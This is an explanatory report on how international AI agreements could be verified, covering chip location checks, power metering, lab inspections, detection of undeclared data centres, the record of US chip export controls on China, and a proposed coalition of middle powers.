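MIRI's researchers would start a record of where chips are before negotiating limits, but a suspicious government would also want to know what those chips are computing and whether its rival has chips that were never recorded. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in much the same way, into declared and undeclared uses of computing. It covers activities that take thousands of chips and several months, so its findings suit Aguirre's cap better than MIRI's limit of 16 unmonitored H100s.

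No AI treaty is in force, so the tools already in use serve other purposes, such as export control and ordinary computer security.

### Where the chips are

A chip register would give every chip an identity and record each change of owner or address, starting at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think this is feasible for new chips because so few plants make and package them. Older chips are harder to trace. They cite Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole, and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. An international register is still only a proposal.

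A location check tests whether a chip is where it is registered to be. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km per second. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its message, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server.

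Suppose a chip registered in Malaysia answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds. The chip cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, because even light would need 17 milliseconds for the round trip. More servers narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer, so an honest owner with a slow connection might fail the check. The timing locates the cryptographic key the chip uses to answer, so the check works only if the hardware prevents anyone from copying that key into another machine.

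Location checks are already in use on a small scale. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software estimates a chip's position from how long it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, as TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* explains. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the software covers more than 100,000 processors, roughly half a per cent of Epoch AI's total. In late November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use the software for American government audits.

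American law may soon go further. The Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill, would direct the Commerce Department to require a location or inventory check on advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, a summary of the Senate version, adds that the department would have a year to study further measures, including ways to verify what chips are doing.

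The chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Companies could comply through signal checks, site inspections or sworn statements, but a sworn statement gives a rival government much less assurance than a signed reply from the chip.

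The Chip Security Act would help officials find a diverted chip but would not let them disable it. CAIS Action Fund's page campaigning for the bill, *The Chip Security Act*, quotes a clause under which the bill cannot be read as requiring kill switches. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require an advanced processor to verify its operating licence before connecting. That would be closer to Aguirre's idea of hardware that stops computing unless someone renews its permission.

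Neither version would let China check chips inside the United States, and China's cybersecurity regulator has already asked Nvidia whether location features could serve as backdoors. A treaty would need servers that both countries trust and hardware that both have examined.

### What the declared chips are doing

| Mechanism | Purpose | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Metering | Compare a data centre's power use or network traffic with its declared work | Prototype for power on a single chip; designs for network recorders |
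| Allow-listed connections | Let a chip exchange data only with approved chips, so that nobody can quietly enlarge a cluster | Proposed |
| Limits on interconnect bandwidth | Slow the traffic between groups of chips enough to hinder training | Proposed |
| Signed training records | Have the hardware certify which code, data and weights it used | Security features exist in current chips; this use of them is proposed |
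| Re-running samples | Repeat parts of a declared computation and compare the results | Proposed |
| Inspectors on site | Examine hardware, records and staff | Deployed in nuclear plants; proposed for AI |

Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips would hamper ordinary training but hardly affect a chatbot. Chips training one model have to keep combining their changes to its weights, whereas a small group of chips can answer users' questions by itself. A model with 250 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, fills 500 gigabytes. A link of 400 gigabits per second can send that in 10 seconds, while a link of 100 megabits per second takes about 11 hours.

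The best evidence so far for metering comes from Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They made 930 five-second recordings of the power draw of one Nvidia H200 chip, measured ten million times a second. The recordings covered 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their method distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even on models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, the step that adjusts the weights.

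That figure is for operators who are not trying to hide anything. Even then, if a meter misread 3% of compliant chips, a data centre with 10,000 of them would have 300 false alarms in each round of checks. Repeated readings would remove random errors, but not errors that recur whenever a chip runs a particular program.

A power meter on the whole building would be cheaper and less intrusive, but it makes the same kind of error, mistaking other work for AI training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tried three decision rules on five workloads that were not training. Every rule labelled all five as training in at least 97% of recordings. One of the five was an ordinary inference service with requests arriving in regular bursts. A few months earlier, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) had pointed out that nobody had published false-positive rates for this method.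 Power readings can give inspectors a reason to look more closely, but they would be poor evidence for accusing a government of breaking a treaty.

Re-running a sample of the calculations gives stronger evidence, and it need not expose a company's secrets. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a scheme in which one device computes a hash of every output file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. A second computer, in a secure enclosure, repeats a small sample of the calculations, checks the hashes, and releases only a signed verdict. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a device that would record a cluster's traffic for such checks.

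A small sample is enough. If a fraction f of the recorded work is false and the auditor repeats n randomly chosen pieces, the chance of finding at least one false piece is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of the record is false, checking 300 pieces at random gives a 95% chance of finding a false one, whether the record contains a hundred thousand pieces or ten million. Rerunning an honest calculation may not give exactly the same result, though, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this variation.

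Re-running cannot reveal unrecorded work, so inspectors have to compare the recorded computation with what the chips could have done. At a large site, a small error in that estimate can hide a lot of computation. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of peak speed perform about 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. If the inspectors' estimate is off by a tenth, they could miss 10^24 FLOP, which is enough for a training run forbidden under MIRI's draft, though only a thousandth of Aguirre's cap.

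Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, think governments could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification, each able to check compliance by itself. Three are technical and use security features in chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The researchers found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but expect the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies, and interviews with staff. Governments could set these up with little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work.

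Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also found many of the ideal technical solutions out of reach, but argued that physical access to data centres could often replace them. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* includes a guess that measures such as recomputing outputs might take around a year to put in place.

### Inspectors inside the laboratories

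Governments don't have to wait for better sensors if inspectors can get enough access to a rival's AI companies. *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians*, an essay from August 2026, proposes "whole-lab inspection," in which American and Chinese inspectors would work in each other's leading AI companies. They could question staff, examine hardware and read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs, but they could not change anything. Companies already keep most of these records for their own use, so the essay argues that governments need only the political will.

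Inspectors of this kind could check rules that meters can't, such as the restriction on algorithm research in MIRI's draft. Scher returns to this subject in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). A new idea doesn't show up in a power reading, but it may well appear in a code repository or a discussion between colleagues. The same records would show whether an engineer or an AI had written the training code, which inspectors would need to know to check compliance with ControlAI's ban on AIs improving AIs.

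The drawback is that each country's inspectors would learn how the other's best laboratories work. The essay replies that states can already steal most of these secrets. That may be true of many companies today, but a government that believed it would be more likely to tighten security than to admit its rival's inspectors. Inspectors would also take home knowledge that a ban on research is supposed to keep from spreading. Military and intelligence laboratories would be even harder to open to inspection.

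In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that fear of spying and doubt about compliance reinforce each other. A country that fears spying restricts inspectors' access, which leaves doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI makes this worse because it can extract more information from the same records, including old ones. Daley wants inspection systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country verify what the inspectors took. He calls it conjecture whether such a system could withstand a hostile state.

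### Finding chips that nobody declared

Inspectors at known sites can't detect forbidden work done elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten consider finding unknown sites the weakest part of verification, because smaller sites are harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings. The table shows their descriptions of three sizes of site and how long each would take, at 40% of peak speed, to reach MIRI's limit and Aguirre's cap.

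| H100-equivalents | Power | Outward signs | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant unusually large for the building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning | 290 days | 790 years |

Epoch AI already combines satellite images of cooling equipment with land-use maps and permits to estimate a data centre's computing capacity, according to 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can in practice detect data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They base this on a single open-source classifier, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed the only four below that size. Intelligence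 agencies may do better.

Electricity records are of limited use for identifying data centres, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, few enough to investigate one by one. Above 0.1 MW, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of other commercial customers use about 0.1 MW. American officials have used power data to track cryptocurrency mining, but no one yet monitors electricity worldwide to enforce limits on AI.

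Supply-chain accounting compares the number of chips that factories have made with the number that inspectors can find. Analysts such as Epoch AI already do this with public information, and a treaty could give inspectors the manufacturers' own records. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million existing chips would remain unaccounted for after further tracing. A million H100s in one place could reach Aguirre's cap in a month, so accounting alone gives little assurance that a rival is complying. But such a site would draw about a gigawatt, which is very hard to hide from satellites. Together, accounting and satellite imagery limit both the total number of chips a rival could hide and the number it could run undetected at any one site.

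These estimates assume that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten say that a determined state might hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Neither they nor Baker and colleagues give a probability of detection. Koopmanschap and Barten leave it out because it depends on what intelligence agencies can do when they combine all their methods.

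A developer might also train without building a large site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes training distributed across several clusters from decentralised training, in which a community contributes the computing. Both make a project harder to detect and to shut down. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that newer training methods could let a well-funded developer exceed several proposed limits using only small sites, at considerable extra cost.

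Seferis and Fist propose a way for cloud providers to recognise customers who split up their work to avoid regulation. For privately owned chips, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* relies on the people a secret network would involve. It might need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. MIRI also expects the initial registration of chips to leave few unregistered ones for such a network.

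The more people a secret project involves, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If each of 500 participants independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting the project, the chance that at least one does is 92%. With 20 participants it is below 10%. Real participants are not independent, because a government can choose loyal staff and threaten all of them at once. Baker and colleagues therefore say that the value of whistleblowing depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Whistleblower rewards are common in other fields, and a bill to reward reports of illegal chip exports passed the US Senate in May 2026 (Senator Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). International protection for people who report a secret AI project is still only a proposal.

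When a tip or satellite picture raises suspicion, treaty members need a way to follow it up. One way is a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site the host has not declared. Such inspections exist in arms control but have only been proposed for AI.

### Comparison with nuclear and chemical inspection

The nuclear monitoring system resembles what Aguirre and MIRI want. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps accounts of nuclear material, and its inspectors check them using measurements, seals and cameras. Chips are well suited to this kind of tracking because they are countable and come from a few factories. The agency also has a standard for how much missing material matters. It treats 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, as roughly enough for a bomb, and it aims to detect a loss of that size within about a month if the material is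 in its most usable forms.

No such standard would last for AI, because the number of chips a dangerous project needs keeps falling, while the amount of plutonium a bomb needs stays about the same. A state can also return diverted uranium, but it can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a model, so inspectors have to detect and stop a forbidden training run before it finishes.

Chemical inspection deals better with dual use. Factories that make pesticides or medicines handle some of the same substances as weapons makers, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention routinely visit civilian plants. The host may cover equipment unrelated to the treaty. That practice could carry over to AI, though chips would be harder to check than chemicals. Inspectors can test a chemical sample to learn what it contains, but the same rack of chips can serve a hospital in the morning and train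 a forbidden model in the afternoon.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's record on undeclared activity is less encouraging. Any member may request a challenge inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013, and inspectors supervised the destruction of the entire stockpile it declared. But the declaration was incomplete, and international investigators later concluded that Syria's air force had continued to use chemical weapons.

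Daley places AI somewhere between missile silos and biology in how easily compliance can be checked. A silo is large, fixed and easy to recognise from above, whereas a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A large data centre is as easy to see as a silo, but its use is hard to determine, as with a fermenter. If training moves to many small sites, those sites will be harder to spot too.

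### How much undetected cheating a treaty could tolerate

In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but Daley points out that both numbers were based on political judgements about how much doubt a government would accept, not on seismology. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests.

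The two-country game shows roughly how much doubt about a rival's compliance would be acceptable for AI. When the risk of catastrophe, p, is 5%, a country should hold back if it is at least 76% confident that its rival is doing the same. Suppose its confidence starts at 50%, and inspectors would catch a cheating rival with probability d and never accuse an honest one. If they find nothing, its confidence rises to 1/(2 − d), which reaches 76% when d is about 68%. A more suspicious government that starts at 30% would need d to be about 86%. If p is 10%, that government needs only a one-in-three chance of detection. Governments that are very afraid of AI can therefore accept quite poor inspections, but those that doubt the danger will ask for better inspections than anyone can yet provide.

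The amount of computing a rival could hide matters as much as the odds of catching it. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, close to the smallest that satellites reliably find, could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. That is an eighth of Aguirre's cap and about 126 times MIRI's limit. About 80 H100s could reach MIRI's limit in a year, so inspectors would have to find every cluster of that size, which no physical method described so far could do.

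Scher and colleagues set the limit on training compute in MIRI's draft so low that a cheat could exceed it many times over without building a model more capable than existing ones. With 10,000 hidden H100s and no better algorithms, a cheat would need about four years to match the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4. If that is long enough for a whistleblower or an intelligence agency to notice, the draft can tolerate a good deal of undetected cheating.

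If algorithms improved sixfold a year, however, the same hidden site could match Grok 4 in about 20 months, most of it spent waiting for better algorithms. How many hidden chips a treaty can tolerate therefore depends heavily on whether it also slows research, and inspectors have no way to measure compliance on research.

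## What chip export controls show about denying a rival compute

Plans like Aguirre's and MIRI's depend on keeping advanced chips away from countries that refuse to join an agreement on AI. The United States has tried to keep such chips from China since October 2022, and its record is the closest thing to a test of whether this works.

### Four years of changing rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules in October 2023. According to BIS, the aim was to limit China's ability to buy or manufacture chips critical for military advantage. In December 2024, the bureau added controls on high-bandwidth memory. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in its summary *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, says that round was meant to delay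 China's advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

Nvidia responded to the early rules by designing weaker chips for the Chinese market. One, the H20, sold well until Washington required a licence for it in April 2025. Washington relented in July, but Beijing then restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025 President Trump allowed sales of the H200, which has roughly six times the H20's performance, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (Tom's Hardware).

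Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions BIS set in January 2026. The bureau would judge each application separately, and shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of what American customers received. A third party would test the chips in the United States, where the government would collect a 25% tariff on them.

### Approvals and deliveries

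By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to a House committee report described in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). But on 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). In August, Tom's Hardware reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s.

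Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it stopped shipping them without explaining why. Financial Express also cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, because $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000 chips at $30,000 each.

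The small deliveries are weak evidence that American export controls work, because much of the resistance to the sales in 2026 came from Beijing. China's economic planning agency approves each purchase individually. In May, buyers with American approval held back from buying after guidance from the Chinese government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

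### The gap in compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The gap between the two countries' largest sites is even wider. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

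Export controls are only one cause of this gap. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they would probably have bought fewer chips even without the controls. Nobody can observe how many more chips China would have had otherwise.

Smuggling has reduced the compute gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. The 90% confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. An earlier study from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone.

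Epoch AI reached its figure using two methods. It first added up the chips that indictments and journalists described as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. About half of these come from one case, in which American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI then adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. For the second method, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each might handle. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000, respectively.

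That agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both methods depend on guesses. The first assumes that investigators and reporters find about a quarter of diverted chips, a rate Epoch AI based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Most of the allegations remain unproven in court. Trade records add some independent support, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

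### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also rent time on chips located outside China. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that its export rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes this rented compute.

Estimates of how much compute China rents are very imprecise. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* calculates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent worldwide. Chinese customers could have rented at most that many, and may have rented far fewer.

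In November 2026 BIS moved to close the gap. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion, unless the chips are for an American company that files monthly reports, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

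The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the new rules might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Nvidia expects no loss, because other customers are waiting for the chips. If Jefferies is even roughly right about how much business the rules affect, renting was a larger leak than smuggling, since all the chips smuggled through 2025 would have cost about $12 billion at the prices in the Supermicro case.

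### What Huawei can make

China's leading AI chip designer is still far behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 against Nvidia's 5.9 million, and that Nvidia's chips are much faster:

| | Huawei, 2026 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Density of the best manufacturing process (million transistors per mm²) | 113 | 224 |

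Huawei's total is under 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei's most powerful chip does 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's less mature software probably widens the gap in practice.

The export controls contribute to both weaknesses. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch AI expects this to limit SMIC to roughly 5-nanometre technology until at least the end of the decade. Memory is currently the tighter limit. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 used processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, much of it from stockpiles. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei is compensating by linking more chips together, with 384 in one system compared with 72 in a comparable Nvidia rack.

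Chinese developers have complained about a shortage of advanced chips, though the evidence is mostly second-hand. American senators quoted DeepSeek as calling the lack of advanced American-designed chips its "single biggest impediment" (Lokmat Times' *Trump’s chip export move to China sparks bipartisan outcry* (2025)). In a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model and got 16,000. Tom's Hardware also reports that DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train a model on Huawei's chips and went back to Nvidia's. Those failures fit Liang's account, although a founder talking to investors has reason to blame hardware for delays.

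### Why Chinese models stay close

Chinese developers had a tenth of the compute, yet MIRI's researchers put their models only about six months behind in 2025. Ten thousand H100s could have trained DeepSeek-V3 in about nine days.

A short lag is what one should expect when AI improves quickly. Suppose two countries have equally good algorithms, devote the same share of their compute to their best model, and expand at the same rate. If one has r times as much compute and effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, the other trails by

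ln r / ln G years.

When one side has 72% of the compute and the other has 10%, r is 7.2. If G is about 30, as recent growth rates suggest, the lag is about seven months. Even a 26-fold gap, the ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's, would mean a lag of just under a year.

The countries may also devote different shares of their compute to their best models. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) points out that even the leading laboratories use only part of the world's AI compute, and China's whole stock at the end of 2025 was about as large as OpenAI's. A Chinese laboratory that got a large enough part of that stock could attempt a model of similar size. It could also learn from published methods and train on the outputs of American models, so it would need fewer resources than the laboratories it was following.

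The compute gap affects how much AI a country can use more than how far its models lag behind. A country with fewer chips can serve fewer customers, run fewer experiments and operate fewer agents at once. As AI does more of the research, these limits could start to make its models lag further.

If members of a treaty stopped expanding their training runs and algorithms improved only threefold a year, G would fall to 3, and the same sevenfold gap in compute would amount to a delay of 1.8 years. A country outside the treaty would also have no new American models to copy. Denying a rival compute would therefore delay it longer during a halt than it has in a race.

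### A lead is easier to keep than a limit

The American controls aim to keep the United States ahead, and 4% of Nvidia's output is a small threat to that lead. An agreement that sets a fixed limit on training has to meet a much stricter standard. The table shows how long various amounts of Chinese computing power would take, at 40% of peak speed, to reach MIRI's limit and Aguirre's cap.

| Source of computing | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
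|---|---|---|---|
| Renting up to the November threshold | 750 | 39 days | 106 years |
| One company's delivery of H200s | 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| Smuggled through 2025 (median) | 660,000 | 1 hour | 44 days |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | 47 minutes | 33 days |
| China's total at the end of 2025 | 2 million | 21 minutes | 14 days |

No laboratory could use all the chips in the last three rows for one training run, and Huawei's chips would probably run further below their peak performance. But a tenth of Huawei's 2026 output could reach Aguirre's cap in eleven months. Export controls this leaky could not hold China to either limit, even if Huawei never came close to matching Nvidia.

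China is also the hardest case. Most countries have no equivalent of Huawei or SMIC, and few could retaliate as China did when it cut off rare-earth minerals and magnets. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said Washington had to resume Nvidia sales to restart those shipments. A smaller country that stayed outside a treaty would have much less to bargain with, though it could still smuggle chips or rent computing power.

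Enforcement has also been uneven, so the record does not show what determined governments could achieve. As of July 2026, the Commerce Department had not added a Chinese company to its main export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. It had also held off on listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, AsiaOne reports, because the administration wanted to avoid tension with Beijing. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Members of a treaty might enforce it more strictly if they feared for their survival, but they would also have trade disputes to settle and companies that wanted to sell chips.

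### Self-sufficiency and trust

Supporters of the controls think denial works and governments should fix the leaks. Chris McGuire, a former American official, argues in *China’s AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, says Huawei's apparent progress came from parts it obtained illegally through shell companies (The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*). Epoch AI's account of Huawei's foreign processors and memory supports his claim that the company relied on outside parts. Epoch AI also estimates that smuggling ten times as much memory as China makes would raise Huawei's output to only about 11% of Nvidia's in 2028.

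Critics reply that denying a rival chips pushes it to replace its foreign suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese firms have worked harder on their own AI chips since the first bans in 2022. The Trump administration similarly argued that selling the H200 to China would discourage Huawei and others from redoubling their efforts (The Indian Express' *China has not yet received any Nvidia H200 chips, US official says*).

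In 2026, Beijing rationed the better chips it was offered and urged companies to buy Chinese ones, which counts against the administration's hope that sales would reverse the effect. Beijing may have wanted its own industry all along, or four years of restrictions may have convinced it that American supply was unreliable. Either way, monitoring under a treaty would have to cover Chinese factories as well as foreign ones, which would require Beijing's consent.

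The controls make that consent harder to get. Beijing has watched Washington try to weaken its chip industry, so it has reason to suspect that a treaty restricting chips has the same purpose. After the November rule, China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures. Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, but that would appeal less to Beijing if it no longer wants to depend on American chips.

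## A coalition that starts without the superpowers

The plans described so far rely on the United States, China or both to go first. In 2025 a group of researchers published a draft agreement that could begin without either. Its first members would be middle powers, countries such as Japan or the United Kingdom that have little chance of winning a race to superintelligence. But together they have large markets and control important stages of the chip supply chain, and they would use both to press other countries, including the superpowers, to accept limits on AI.

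### The Vassal's Wager

The same researchers explained earlier, in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, why a middle power might want such an agreement. They expect that once AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI will improve it fastest, so its lead will keep growing until it has a decisive strategic advantage. They think that without international coordination, the race will end with one superpower dominating everyone, humanity losing control of AI, or a major war started by a superpower that can see it is losing.

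A middle power can do little about the AI race alone. It may instead ally with one superpower and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty, which the researchers call the Vassal's Wager. The wager succeeds only if the patron wins the race, keeps control of its AI and avoids a devastating war. If a government puts the chance of winning at 50% and the chances of keeping control and avoiding war at 80% each, the chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 32%. Even if all three happened, the ally would depend entirely on its patron's goodwill.

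The argument depends on AI becoming powerful enough to determine everything else. The researchers accept that the future is harder to predict if progress levels off before AI can automate its own development. A government that expects such a plateau may find an alliance with a superpower attractive. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, points out that an ally gets advanced technology without paying to develop it, and describes the United Arab Emirates as a valued partner of the United States, "not a vassal state". It also warns that junior partners have few options if the superpower's priorities change. The coalition is therefore likely to appeal only to governments that already take superintelligence seriously.

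### From trade restrictions to self-defence

Members would accept a shared system of limits and inspections. The proposal suggests borrowing this system from Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft, and concentrates on how to make other countries accept it too.

Members would begin by restricting exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. ASML could no longer freely supply a factory in Arizona, and a Japanese company might have to give up ChatGPT. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent, since its members restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it.

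Members would also agree in advance on red lines for AI research and a penalty for crossing each one. The more dangerous the line, the heavier the penalty, rising from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally complete economic isolation. An outsider would therefore know which penalty its next step would bring. All members would impose each penalty at the same time, so the outsider would have to spread any retaliation across the whole group.

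In extreme cases, members would treat dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to defend themselves, whether or not that claim had legal merit. Some middle powers have nuclear weapons, but the researchers consider a nuclear threat a poor deterrent here because the threshold for acting on it would be vague and nobody could carry it out gradually.

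Economic pressure is meant to bring in a superpower first. As the coalition grows, staying outside becomes more expensive. Eventually, either superpower could badly damage the other by joining, because the one left outside would then face both the coalition and its rival.

The two-country game gives a rough idea of when a superpower would switch. Suppose its rival is racing, and the coalition can stop the rival only with the superpower's help. If it joins, there is a chance s that the rival stops, and both get the 6 points for mutual restraint. If it stays outside and races, it pays penalties worth c points. With p as the chance of catastrophe once anyone builds AGI, joining is better if

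s > (5 − 5p − c)/(6 + 100p).

When p is 5% and there are no penalties, the superpower needs a 43% chance of stopping its rival for joining the coalition to be better than racing. Penalties worth 2 points, a fifth of the prize for winning, reduce that to 25%. When p is 1%, it needs 71% without penalties and 42% with them. In the original game, a country facing a determined racer always did better by racing too. The coalition could change that because joining would give the country a way to stop the racer.

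This calculation still depends heavily on fear of AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of two superpowers, in which a moratorium serves each state's interest once the perceived harm of losing control is large enough compared with the other payoffs. The paper also cites evidence that people around the world increasingly see superintelligence as dangerous. It is a preprint, co-written by Aguirre.

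### Who would have to sign

The agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. Until then, a country could sign without antagonising anyone much or paying for sanctions too weak to work. The table uses rounded 2025 figures, with GDP at market exchange rates.

| | GDP ($ trillion) | Share of world GDP | Population (million) | Share of world population |
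|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 21 | 18% | 450 | 5.5% |
| Japan | 4.3 | 3.7% | 123 | 1.5% |
| United Kingdom | 4.0 | 3.4% | 70 | 0.9% |
| Canada | 2.3 | 2.0% | 41 | 0.5% |
| South Korea | 1.9 | 1.6% | 52 | 0.6% |
| **These five** | **33.5** | **29%** | **736** | **9%** |
| India | 4.1 | 3.5% | 1,460 | 18% |
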